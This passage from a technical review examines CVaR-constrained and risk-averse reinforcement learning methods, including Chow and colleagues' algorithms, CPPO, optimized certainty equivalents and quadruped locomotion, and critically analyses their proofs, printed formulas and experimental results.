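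*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Dohyeong Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds constraints. Its outer problem adjusts the variables that represent the risk measures, and its inner problem finds the best policy for the current values of those variables. The paper proves convergence to a globally optimal policy, but only for the tabular case. Its continuous-control experiments use neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

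### Optimized certainty equivalents

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, make the order of minimisation explicit. An optimized certainty equivalent is a risk measure of the form

min over ν of { ν + E[g(Z − ν)] }

where Z is a loss and g is a function that penalises losses above ν. Choosing g(u) = u⁺/(1 − α) gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. The framework allows any such measure, or a plain average, in the objective and in each constraint.

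Lee and colleagues first let the algorithm choose ν freely. Their argument that this leaves the solution unchanged is based on a proof by Chow and colleagues. They then put ν outermost, λ inside it and the policy innermost. Their main duality result is that this partial relaxation is exact if the optimal ν lies in a range of values for which some policy is strictly within the limit. Otherwise, it is only approximate. In the two-action example, the condition holds for every ν from 0 to just under 5, because always playing safe then keeps H below 5. If the policy is a neural network that can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the remaining gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). The range of suitable ν isn't known in advance, so Lee and colleagues recommend starting from a reasonable guess.

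They criticise earlier work, including Chow and colleagues', for not establishing a meaningful relation between the original problem and its Lagrangian relaxation. This criticism is largely justified for global optima, given the gap of 0.25. It is too strong for local optima, because the saddle-point theorem that Chow and colleagues cite does establish such a relation. The weak part of Chow and colleagues' work is their argument that the algorithm reaches a saddle point.

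#### Risk per step instead of per episode

The duality result concerns a different constraint from the one in the original algorithms. Lee and colleagues apply the CVaR to the cost of single steps, weighted by the discounted occupation measure. Like the long-run CVaR criterion mentioned earlier, this constraint needs no augmented state. Its main practical advantage is that any standard algorithm can train the policy.

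The disadvantage is that a per-step limit ignores how costs build up within an episode. Suppose episodes last ten steps and there is no discounting. Under one policy, one episode in ten has a cost of 1 at every step, and the others cost nothing. Under another, every episode has exactly one step with a cost of 1. A tenth of all steps cost 1 in both cases, so the per-step CVaR at α = 0.9 is 1 for both policies. The CVaR of the total cost is 10 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

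#### The algorithm and its guarantee

Each iteration of the algorithm has three stages:

1. Hold ν and λ fixed, and train the policy with a standard method on the reward r − λ( ν + (v − ν)⁺/(1 − α) − c ), where v is the constrained quantity at that step and c is its limit.
2. Run the resulting policy to collect one or more episodes.
3. Use those episodes to take one gradient step on λ and one on ν.

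The convergence theorem assumes that first-stage training is nearly optimal, with a remaining error that changes the gradients for ν and λ by at most δ. It also assumes that the inner problem's optimal value changes smoothly with ν and λ, and Lee and colleagues describe how to enforce this by adding a little random noise. Under these assumptions, one episode per iteration is enough for ν to approach a stationary point. When sampling noise dominates, the number of iterations needed for an accuracy of ε grows as ε^(−8), so halving ε takes 256 times as many iterations, each of which includes a full round of policy training. The accuracy cannot improve beyond a floor set by δ. The theorem doesn't bound how far the returned policy may exceed the limit.

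The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen iteration. In the two-action example, once ν is near 0 and λ is near 0.05, a solver that always finds the exact optimum returns p = 0 or p = 1, depending on whether λ is above or below 0.05. To keep the average of H at the limit, it must return p = 1 in about a quarter of the iterations. Someone who draws one policy and keeps it has a one-in-four chance of getting a CVaR of 10. Drawing a new policy for every episode gives a CVaR of exactly 5, as in the coin-flip mixture.

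Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds without conditions. If full strong duality means that λ can also come before ν in the order of optimisation, the two-action example suggests that it does not always hold.

#### Experiments

The experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, with PPO as the inner solver and Gaussian noise on every action to make the tasks less predictable. Training lasted between 5 and 18 million steps. On four navigation tasks with the simple point robot at level 1, Lee and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO, which has no constraint. The scores are averages over the last ten episodes:

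| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The zero costs are notable, but ten episodes are too few to show that violations are rare. A policy that violated the constraint in one episode out of ten would still complete ten episodes without a violation about 35% of the time. On Button, the constrained agent also lost nearly 90% of the reward. Lee and colleagues state that no other PPO-based method in the benchmark's published results reaches zero cost. But training toward a positive cost limit gives little incentive to reduce the cost to zero, so the comparison does not show that the CVaR produces the zero costs.

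The navigation tasks also cannot distinguish a CVaR limit from a mean-cost limit, because the constrained cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If a share q of steps is unsafe, the mean cost is q and the per-step CVaR is q/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1. For any c below 1, keeping the CVaR at or below c is therefore the same as keeping the mean cost at or below the stricter limit c(1 − α).

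The velocity tasks are more informative because speed varies continuously. With tuned step sizes, λ and ν settled into small oscillations around steady values. Over 100 evaluation episodes, the learned ν matched the corresponding upper percentile of the agent's speed, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs long training, careful tuning of both step sizes, and more computation than methods that limit only the average.

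## Tests of the original algorithms on optimal stopping and advertising

Chow and Ghavamzadeh tested the 2014 algorithms on one simulated problem, in which a buyer decides when to purchase. In 2018, Chow and colleagues used the same problem with chance constraints as well as CVaR constraints, and added an advertising task. In every experiment, the agent optimises the average of one quantity and limits the tail of that same quantity, rather than that of a separate constraint cost.

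### The buyer's problem

At each step the buyer sees a price and either accepts it, which ends the episode, or pays a small charge to wait. If she waits, the price randomly rises or falls by a fixed factor. With rewards in place of costs, this is the problem of pricing an American option, a contract whose holder chooses when to exercise it.

In the 2018 version the price starts at 1, doubles with probability 0.65 and halves otherwise. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, the discount factor is 0.95, and the buyer must accept whatever price she faces at step 20. There is also a price threshold K = 5. The paper describes K as a maximum but sets the purchase cost to max(K, c), where c is the current price. That must be a misprint for min(K, c), because with max no episode could cost less than about 3.07, and every mean cost in the results is below 2. With min, buying at price c after k steps of waiting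 gives a total cost of

G = 2(1 − 0.95ᵏ) + 0.95ᵏ · min(5, c)

The first term is the accumulated waiting charge. In the most expensive possible episode, the price doubles three times in a row and the buyer then accepts, for a total cost of about 4.57.

### The 2014 results

The conference paper compared three CVaR-constrained algorithms with versions that only minimise the mean:

| Algorithm (2014) | Mean cost | Variance | CVaR | Share of episodes at or above the limit |
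|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 0.878 | 0.265 | 2.086 | 5.8% |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.113 | 0.111 | 1.762 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.196 | 0.640 | 2.648 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, SPSA | 1.203 | 0.294 | 2.387 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, semi-trajectory | 1.217 | 0.375 | 2.389 | 2.6% |

The constraint lowered the CVaR of policy gradient by about 16% but raised its mean cost by 27%. With the actor-critic algorithms, it lowered the CVaR by about 10% and raised the mean cost by less than 2%. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the constraint, since both constrained actor-critic policies had a higher CVaR and a higher mean cost than policy gradient without the constraint.

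One conference reviewer was disappointed that the experiments showed little about scalability or robustness, and pointed to the Tetris experiments of Tamar and colleagues. Another found the differences between the algorithms very small and asked for a problem that requires risk aversion. Chow and Ghavamzadeh replied that the experiments were a proof of concept and that they had spent little time tuning. They also reported that their policy gradient algorithm had achieved a better CVaR than an extension of Tamar and colleagues' method on the same problem, but they gave no figures.

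### The 2018 results

The journal version set α = 0.95 and β = 3, with N = 500,000 sampled episodes for the policy gradient algorithms. The policies were softmax functions over 1,024 radial basis features, and the actor-critic policies also received the remaining allowance s. After each algorithm converged, Chow and colleagues ran its final policy for 10,000 test episodes:

| Algorithm (2018) | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR | VaR |
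|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.464 | 4.005 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.058 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.331 | 3.220 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, SPSA | 1.326 | 0.322 | 2.145 | 1.283 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, semi-trajectory | 1.343 | 0.346 | 2.208 | 1.290 |
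| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 0.753 | 4.006 | 2.300 |

Both unconstrained policies exceed the CVaR limit of 3, and all three CVaR-constrained policies meet it. The constraint cuts the policy gradient agent's CVaR by more than half but raises its mean cost by 70%. It raises the semi-trajectory actor-critic's mean cost by 21%.

All three also stay well below the limit, by 0.8 to 1.0, so they gave up more average performance than the constraint required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and note that earlier constrained algorithms had the same problem. At a saddle point with slack, λ is zero and the policy is a local minimum of the mean cost alone. If the policy gradient run reached such a point, it ended at a local minimum with a mean cost 70% higher than the one the unconstrained run found.

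That policy appears to wait for the price to double and then buy. Buying at a price of 2 gives a total cost of exactly 2 at any step, because the waiting charges and the discount cancel out. A buyer who always did this would have a mean just under 2 and a VaR and CVaR of 2, which almost exactly matches the row in the table. The cost is very predictable, but it is odd for a buyer to wait for a higher price.

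The chance-constrained agents instead receive a fixed penalty λ for each episode that costs 3 or more, however large the cost, and such episodes may make up at most 5% of the total. The actor-critic version met this limit by lowering the VaR from 3.220 to 2.300. But its CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, rose from 3.331 to 4.006, close to the maximum cost of 4.57. Its mean cost and variance were also higher than the unconstrained agent's. The policy gradient version did not have this problem, so the constraint allows a worse tail but does not always lead to one.

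### Buying at once

A buyer who accepts the starting price pays exactly 1 in every episode, so her mean cost and her CVaR are both 1, lower than in any row of the table. Under the published rules, with min in place of max, this is the best possible policy, since the price rises by 47.5% per step on average while the discount is only 5%. It is also 2 below the limit. The problem therefore has no conflict between a low mean and a thin tail. Neither the constrained nor the unconstrained agents found this policy, and the constrained agents' higher means are due to failed optimisation, not to the constraint itself.

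With these settings, a rise followed by a fall returns the price to where it was, so only k + 1 prices are possible after k steps. The whole episode has 231 combinations of price and time, fewer than the 1,024 features, and dynamic programming can solve the unconstrained problem exactly. Chow and colleagues state that they chose approximate methods because the number of states grows exponentially with T, but it doesn't with these settings.

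The actor-critic's extra state variable s is also redundant in this task. Until the buyer accepts, her accumulated cost consists only of waiting charges, which depend only on the number of steps, so for a given ν the time step already determines s. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) prove more generally that when the whole reward arrives at the moment of stopping, a rule based only on the current state and time can maximise the CVaR.

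Jeong and Hong also use the fact that the buyer's decisions do not affect the price. Suppose a policy stops with probability 0.5 at the first step, stops with probability 0.5 at the second if it gets there, and must stop at the third. On any given price path, it stops at the three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The algorithm can therefore differentiate the average over all three outcomes, whereas an ordinary policy gradient uses only the sampled one. On 24 versions of an option-pricing task, their method achieved the highest average CVaR and the shortest training time of the CVaR methods tested. The result does not rank the algorithms of 2014 and 2018, because they were not among the five baselines and Jeong and Hong's method maximises the CVaR without a constraint. It does show that a general algorithm leaves much of the structure of optimal stopping unused.

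The results of the SPSA actor-critic suggest that the simulator did not follow the published rules exactly. The algorithm's VaR is 1.283, which is also the total cost of waiting for 20 steps. Its mean is 1.326, which matches 0.95 × 1.283 + 0.05 × 2.145, so nearly all episodes outside the worst 5% must have cost about 1.283. The buyer would then usually have waited until the end and paid nothing for the goods, although the rules require a purchase at the last step. Even then, buying at once would beat every row in the table.

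### The advertising task

The second 2018 experiment used an Adobe simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. A vector of 31 numbers describes each user. At each of 15 steps, the agent shows an advertisement from one of four classes and earns a reward if the user clicks. The aim is to maximise a user's total clicks, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step, while keeping the average of the worst returns at or above 0.12 (a CVaR limit of −0.12 on the negative return). The policies used 4,096 features.

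The last column of this table is not in the paper, but follows from the mean and the reported CVaR if the latter is an average over 95% of users:

| Algorithm | Mean return | Reported average of the worst returns | Implied average for the top 5% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 0.396 | 0.037 | 7.2 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 0.126 | 3.3 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 0.581 | 0 | 11.6 |
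| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 0.137 | 2.5 |

Both constrained agents met the limit, this time by a small margin. The mean fell by 28% for policy gradient and 56% for the actor-critic.

The reported values fit an average over the worst 95% of users, which leaves out only the best 5%. They cannot be averages over the worst 5%, even though the paper's notation implies that they are. A single click is worth at least 0.75 even at the last step, so a mean of 0.396 means that at most 53% of users clicked. The worst 5% of users never clicked under any of the four policies, so their average return is zero and no row would meet the limit of 0.12.

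On that reading, the constraint spread clicks across more users rather than protecting against rare disasters. The unconstrained actor-critic earned all of its clicks from at most 5% of users, who clicked on almost every advertisement. The constrained agents earned far less from the heaviest clickers and more from everyone else. A company might well want that, because a policy that relies on a few heavy clickers is fragile. But Chow and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that worst-case revenue stays above a company target, and the worst case for an individual user was still no clicks.

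### How far the evidence goes

These experiments show that the algorithms run and that, on these tasks, they produce policies with a lower CVaR than their unconstrained counterparts. They are much weaker evidence about which algorithm to use, because the published figures cover only one converged policy per method. The 10,000 test episodes measure how much results vary between episodes, not between training runs. On the advertising task, two unconstrained agents with the same objective differ by 0.185 in mean return, which is more than the 0.109 by which the constraint lowered the policy gradient agent's mean return.

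Both papers also compare their algorithms only with agents that ignore risk. Neither includes an agent with a limit on its average cost, which would have shown whether the tail needs a separate constraint.

The scale of the function approximation is another limitation. Chow and colleagues used a third-order Fourier basis for the advertising policies, which needs 4ᵈ features for a full basis over d inputs. Their 4,096 features are enough for six inputs, while all 31 would need more than 10¹⁸. The data requirement is just as hard to meet on other tasks. If a batch on the advertising task holds a million episodes, as the algorithm implies, one policy update uses 15 million steps, about as many as Lee and colleagues used for an entire training run on some of their robot tasks. Later researchers reran the 2014 policy gradient algorithm with neural networks on MuJoCo locomotion, where such large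 batches are impractical.

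## PPO with a CVaR constraint

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced CVaR proximal policy optimization (CPPO) in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* and reran the 2014 algorithm as a baseline. CPPO keeps that algorithm's VaR variable, multiplier and Lagrangian, but uses PPO to improve average performance. It has no separate safety cost. The agent maximises the average of its total discounted reward, R, while keeping the average R of its worst episodes above a limit. In the earlier notation, G and J both equal −R.

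### From fragile policies to a tail constraint

Ying and colleagues wanted policies that still work when deployment differs from training, either because the environment behaves differently (a heavier robot, for example) or because the agent's observations are wrong. They tie both problems to the value function range, the gap in expected future reward between the best and worst states.

If every state were equally good, a disturbance that sent the agent to the wrong state would cost nothing. Suppose that a disturbance moves at most a share ε of the probability from some next states to others. The average return then changes by at most

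γ/(1 − γ) · ε · (value function range)

Each step can go wrong with probability ε, each mistake loses at most the whole range, and the factor γ/(1 − γ) sums the discounted steps. The printed theorem has an extra factor of 2, but its proof gives the smaller bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 times the range, so moving 1% of the probability could lower a policy's performance by almost the entire gap between the values of its best and worst states.

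The bound for wrong observations has a similar form, with ε measuring how much the action probabilities change when the agent sees the wrong state. It has a second term, 2ε/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step reward, which accounts for the immediate effect of choosing the wrong actions. Narrowing the value function range doesn't reduce that term.

Ying and colleagues try to raise the value of the worst state, because lowering the value of the best one would conflict with earning reward. Focusing on a single worst state can make a policy too cautious, so they use the average value over the worst 1−α share of starting states instead. State values are hard to estimate accurately, so they substitute the returns of whole episodes, which the agent can measure. They prove that the average return of the worst episodes is never higher than the average value of the worst starting states, because the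 worst episodes include unlucky runs from good starting states. Keeping the average return of the worst episodes above a limit therefore keeps the average value of the worst starting states above it too.

The argument's weak point is that the robustness bounds depend on the worst of all states, such as a robot halfway through a fall, while the constraint covers only the values of starting states. In MuJoCo the starting positions are nearly identical and have similar values, so the average value of the worst ones is close to the ordinary average return. On those tasks the constraint therefore guarantees little more than a minimum average return. A tail constraint may still make a policy more robust, but these theorems don't explain why it would.

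### The saddle-point problem

The average return over the worst 1−α share of episodes, or tail return for short, has its own version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

tail return = max over ν of { ν − E[(ν − R)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here ν, which Ying and colleagues write as η, is a return instead of a cost. It settles at the level that separates the worst 1−α share of episodes from the rest. CPPO looks for a saddle point of

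L(θ, ν, λ) = −E[R] + λ ( β − ν + E[(ν − R)⁺] / (1 − α) )

by minimising over θ and ν and maximising over λ. This is the same order as in the original algorithms, so the same duality gap can arise.

Suppose ten episodes have returns of 20, 40, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 100 and 100. The average is 76, and at α = 0.8 the tail return is (20 + 40)/2 = 30. With ν = 50 and λ = 0.5, the episode that returned 40 gets a penalty weight of 0.5 × 5 × 10 = 25, the one that returned 20 gets 75, and the other eight get none.

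### The update and its printed signs

In each epoch, CPPO collects N episodes, estimates an advantage for each step and then updates ν, θ, λ and the critic. The ν and λ updates are those of the original algorithm with the signs adapted to returns. The policy update combines two terms:

θ ← θ − ζ [ (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ · λ/(1 − α) · (ν − Rᵢ)⁺ − (1/(NT)) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢₜ , g(ε, Aᵢₜ) ) ]

Here rᵢₜ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action at step t of episode i, and Aᵢₜ is that action's advantage. The advantage measures reward, so it is positive for better-than-usual actions. The function g(ε, A) provides the usual PPO clipping and equals (1 + ε)A when A is positive and (1 − ε)A when A is negative.

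The tail term has no clipping and no critic. It multiplies zᵢ, the summed gradient of the log-probabilities, by the shortfall of the whole episode, whereas the PPO term weights each action separately. In the example, the update uses a weight of 75 to push down the probability of every action in the episode that returned 20, including the sensible ones.

Algorithm 2 in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the PPO term, where the formula above has a minus. Since the step subtracts everything in the brackets, the printed version would lower the PPO objective and train the agent to earn less reward. The gradient that Ying and colleagues derive in the main text has the correct sign. The critic's update has a similar error. It adds the gradient of the squared prediction error instead of subtracting it, which would push the predictions away from their targets. Both are probably misprints,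 since a program with these signs is very unlikely to have matched PPO, but implementing the pseudocode literally will produce an agent that fails.

The two terms also have different scales. The PPO term is an average over all NT steps, while zᵢ is a sum over the T steps of an episode. With 1,000-step episodes, the penalty is 1,000 times stronger relative to the objective than the Lagrangian implies. The multiplier can settle at a value 1,000 times lower to offset this, so the mismatch mostly affects the choice of the multiplier's step size. The algorithm has no schedule for shrinking the step sizes, so Chow and colleagues' convergence theorem does not apply.

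### A limit that moves with the policy

Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed β is unreasonable because returns improve so much during training. CPPO instead resets β every epoch to the average return of the worst K of the previous epoch's N episodes. They set K/N larger than the tail share in the constraint.

In the ten-episode example, K = 4 gives β = (20 + 40 + 70 + 80)/4 = 52.5. The next policy's worst fifth of episodes must therefore average at least as high a return as the worst two fifths did before. If the policy stopped changing, its tail return would stay at 30, which is 22.5 below β, and λ would keep rising without limit because Algorithm 2 sets no upper bound on it. The shortfall disappears only if the worst K episodes all have the same return.

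The limit also falls when returns fall. If a bad update lowers every return by 20, the next limit drops by 20 too, so a user cannot use CPPO to require that the worst 5% of runs earn at least a given amount. The constraint steadily pushes the returns of the worst episodes closer to those of the merely poor ones, but satisfying it at the end of training would not guarantee any particular level of safety.

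### A lower bound that can be empty

Ying and colleagues also bound how much average return the constraint can cost. Let J* be the best average return without a constraint, and let M be an upper limit on the return of any episode. They prove that the best constrained policy has an average return of at least

(J* − αM) / (1 − α)

With J* = 90, M = 100 and α = 0.95, the bound is (90 − 95)/0.05 = −100, which holds trivially if returns cannot be negative. The bound is positive only when J* exceeds αM, so here the unconstrained policy must average more than 95 out of 100. At J* = 99, the bound is 80.

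A simpler fact in the proof is often more useful. The average return over all episodes cannot be lower than the average over the worst ones, so any policy that meets the limit has an average return of at least β. With β = 60, this gives a lower bound of 60 instead of −100. Both statements assume that some policy can meet the limit, which isn't guaranteed when β always lies above the current tail return.

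### Results on MuJoCo

For each algorithm, Ying and colleagues trained ten policies with different random seeds on each of five locomotion tasks. The table shows the average total reward and its standard deviation. Vanilla policy gradient is the basic method without PPO's clipping, and the 2014 algorithm is Chow and Ghavamzadeh's CVaR-constrained policy gradient with a neural network.

| Task | Vanilla policy gradient | 2014 algorithm | PPO | CPPO |
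|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.8 ± 0.0 | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 3372.2 ± 301.4 | 3514.7 ± 247.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 896.9 ± 531.1 | 928.7 ± 562.9 | 3245.4 ± 947.3 | 3680.5 ± 1121.3 |
| Walker2d | 628.6 ± 229.4 | 596.7 ± 219.9 | 2946.3 ± 944.3 | 3194.0 ± 648.2 |
| Swimmer | 48.3 ± 11.3 | 55.4 ± 18.8 | 122.0 ± 7.9 | 182.5 ± 46.0 |
| Hopper | 888.4 ± 209.5 | 1039.2 ± 21.1 | 2726.0 ± 886.0 | 3144.6 ± 158.4 |

The 2014 algorithm did about as well as vanilla policy gradient on every task, so its poor scores come from the underlying optimiser, and the CVaR constraint had little effect on them. Ying and colleagues also attribute CPPO's lead over the 2014 algorithm to better optimisation techniques. TRPO, a trust-region method without a CVaR constraint, scored between vanilla policy gradient and PPO on all five tasks.

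CPPO has the highest average on all five tasks, but its lead over PPO is mostly small compared with the spread between seeds. The lead is about four times its standard error on Swimmer, but only 0.7 to 1.5 times on the other four tasks, where it could easily be chance. CPPO's results varied much less than PPO's on Hopper, but much more on Swimmer.

Even a reliable gain in average reward would not show that the constraint works as a constraint. As Ying and colleagues note, the best policy under a constraint cannot have a higher average return than the best policy without one, so CPPO can beat PPO only when PPO has not found its optimum. They suggest that penalising low-return episodes also helps the average, which is plausible because the tail term adds a learning signal in the same direction as the objective.

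Whether a low return indicates a safety failure depends on the task. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so a low return often indicates a failure. Swimmer, the only task with a clear gain, has no such failure, and a low return there just means slow swimming. Ying and colleagues only report average rewards, so their results don't show whether CPPO raised the tail return or met its moving limit.

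#### Changed mass and noisy observations

The robustness tests are closer to the paper's purpose. Ying and colleagues ran policies trained at the normal body mass on heavier and lighter versions of HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer and Hopper. Every algorithm lost more reward as the mass moved further from its training value, but CPPO had the highest rewards, most visibly on Swimmer and Hopper. The results were similar when they added Gaussian noise to the observations. CPPO also had a clear advantage on HalfCheetah under adversarial noise, which uses the network's gradient to find a small, harmful change to each observation.

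These results are hard to interpret because CPPO was already ahead on Swimmer and Hopper before any disturbance, so its higher curves under disturbance partly reflect that initial lead. The paper has no table of how much performance each algorithm lost. The vanilla policy gradient and the 2014 algorithm barely declined, which Ying and colleagues attribute to their low value function range. Those policies earned little in any state, so their performance could fall only slightly, and a small range alone does not indicate a good policy.

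### Clipping the tail penalty for a walking robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, applied the same Lagrangian to a four-legged robot that follows velocity commands. Like Ying and colleagues, they constrain the tail of the reward and justify this with the range of the value function, so their argument has the same gap between starting states and all states. Their α is the share of the distribution in the tail, but the values below are given as confidence levels.

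They consider the direct policy gradient too fragile because whole-episode estimates are noisy, large updates can cause sudden drops in performance, and waiting for complete episodes wastes time when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel. They use PPO for the objective and change the tail term in two ways.

One change is to cut each episode after T steps and estimate the rest with the critic:

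R̃ = (discounted reward over the first T steps) + γᵀ V(s_T)

Using the critic's prediction V(s_T) in place of the rewards after step T makes the constraint looser. The prediction averages over all possible outcomes after that step, so a later fall doesn't show up as a low return. Even with a perfect critic, the tail average of the resulting return R̃ is at least as high as that of the full return, for the same reason that the tail average of the starting values is at least as high as that of the returns.

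The other change is to clip the tail penalty in the style of PPO, so that extreme returns do not produce unbounded gradients when the tail share is small. Writing x for the shortfall (ν − R̃)⁺ and r for the probability ratio, the policy loss includes

λ/(1 − α) · E[ min( r·x , (1 + δ)·x ) ]

where δ is the clipping threshold. The shortfall x is never negative, so this simplifies to x · min(r, 1 + δ). Training lowers the loss, so for actions in bad episodes it pushes r down. But the clip takes effect only if r rises above 1 + δ, for example because the PPO term favours the same action. The penalty's gradient then vanishes just when the penalty should be working against the increase, while nothing limits the push downwards. To limit that push, the loss would need x · max(r, 1 − δ), which is what standard PPO clipping gives for an action with an advantage of −x. The released results may come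 from code that differs from the printed formula.

Neither form of clipping bounds the weight itself. At the start of each round, r equals 1, so the first gradient step is the same with or without the clip, however large x is. Clipping can restrict only later steps on the same batch.

#### The other updates

Zeng and Dixit leave the gradients for ν and λ unclipped, so that these variables reflect the true constraint:

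ν ← ν − ζ_ν · λ ( P(R̃ ≤ ν)/(1 − α) − 1 )

λ ← λ + ζ_λ ( β − ν + E[(ν − R̃)⁺]/(1 − α) )

They keep λ between zero and a fixed ceiling, λ_max. The limit moves here too, as a running average of the VaR:

β ← 0.3 · VaR + 0.7 · β

The VaR is the best return in the tail, so it is at least as high as the tail's average. Zeng and Dixit chose it as the threshold to keep the constraint active. On the ten returns above, the VaR is 40 and the tail return is 30, so an unchanging policy falls 10 short and λ rises to λ_max, which then determines the strength of the penalty. When returns improve quickly, β lags behind and the constraint can be slack for a time.

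#### Simulation results

Training took about 15 minutes for 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground, with random variations in joint stiffness and sensor noise. At α = 0.75, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar average return by the end of training. CPPO was unstable and slower to converge. Zeng and Dixit cite this as a reason to use clipping and truncated returns, but the CPPO baseline lacked both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Two methods that maximise the CVaR directly learned less from successful episodes.

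They then trained policies at five confidence levels between 0.25 and 0.95, along with PPO, and tested them under eight changes that did not occur in training. They used ten seeds per level and 1,000 simulations per policy.

| Change from training | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in the velocity reading, joint commands 0.05 seconds late, ground uneven by up to 10 cm, random pushes | α = 0.95 |
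| Random friction, outdated sensor readings 60% of the time | α = 0.75 |
| Joint stiffness anywhere from 10 to 50, a 20-degree slope | PPO |

The abstract's claim of nearly twice the mean and tail performance holds for only two of the eight changes, the drifting noise and the delay. Zeng and Dixit suggest that PPO did better on stiffness and slope because these changes were closest to the training conditions, but training took place on flat ground and varied the stiffness only from 22 to 27. These tests measure tail performance, unlike the MuJoCo results for CPPO, and are better evidence that the constraint can help under a shift. The benefit depends on the kind of shift, which a user may not know in advance.

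#### Choosing the risk level on the robot

To avoid choosing α in advance, Zeng and Dixit let the robot pick among its trained policies while it runs. They use a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. The robot tries each policy once and then always runs the one with the highest value of

m + √( 2v · ln(3/δₑ) / n ) + 3B · ln(3/δₑ) / n

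where m and v are the mean and variance of that policy's rewards so far, n is the number of times the robot has tried it, B is the range of possible rewards, and δₑ is a small number that shrinks as trials accumulate. The last two terms are large for policies with few trials, so the robot keeps testing them until it is fairly confident that they are worse.

Zeng and Dixit ran three of the policies on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. On the ramp it had to walk at 0.7 metres per second, and on the grass it had to walk over hidden soccer cones 11 cm high for 80 seconds without falling.

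| Setting | Policy | Success rate | Time (seconds) | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.95 | 100% | 18.0 | 1.05 |
| Flat | α = 0.75 | 100% | 15.0 | 1.31 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 12.0 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | α = 0.95 | 55% | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| Ramp | α = 0.75 | 70% | 12.5 | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 7.4 | 1.18 |
| Grass | α = 0.95 | 85% | 77.0 | 1.01 |
| Grass | α = 0.75 | 60% | 59.2 | 1.14 |
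| Grass | PPO | 55% | 64.2 | 1.09 |

The time is how long the robot took on the flat ground and the ramp, and how long it stayed upright on the grass. PPO was fastest on the ramp and fell most often, while the α = 0.75 policy developed a stable trot. The α = 0.95 policy had the best success rate on the grass, but when Zeng and Dixit commanded full speed, it sometimes stopped moving after a foot got caught in a cone.

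Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and setting, but 15 trials cannot produce success rates of 30% or 70%, even after rounding to the nearest 5%. All the percentages are consistent with 20 trials. With either number of trials, the 40-point gap between α = 0.75 and PPO on the ramp is suggestive, but the 5-point gap on the grass is too small to indicate a difference.

In seven trials per setting, the bandit settled on PPO for flat ground and on α = 0.75 for the ramp within 5,000 control steps, or about two minutes. On the grass it split its choices almost evenly between these two policies. It dropped α = 0.95, which stayed upright most often but earned the least reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit does not account for execution risk. It evaluates each choice over only ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds, which is rarely long enough to capture the full consequences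 of a stumble. Their hardware experiments also relied on a motion-capture system to measure the robot's speed, and most outdoor settings lack one.

### Other PPO variants and language models

Few other recent PPO methods enforce a CVaR constraint. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues does, with a fixed limit, but the limit applies to the cost of single steps. *ClauseLens* (2025), a PPO system for pricing reinsurance contracts, has "CVaR-constrained" in its subtitle but uses CVaR in its objective, computing the policy gradient only from the episodes with the lowest rewards. Its constraints apply to average violations of regulatory and company rules, which it penalises with multipliers.

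All PPO methods also need new episodes from the current policy for each update. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) lists this as a limit on the sample efficiency of two trust-region methods with CVaR constraints, and the same limit applies to CPPO.

For language models, tail risk appears mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write responses that a learned reward model scores highly. Each episode is a single response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) maximises the CVaR of the reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and imposes no constraint. A small network, trained together with the policy, predicts the VaR for each prompt and risk level. The tail therefore consists of the worst responses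 to the same prompt. A single ν for all prompts would fill the tail with responses to difficult prompts.

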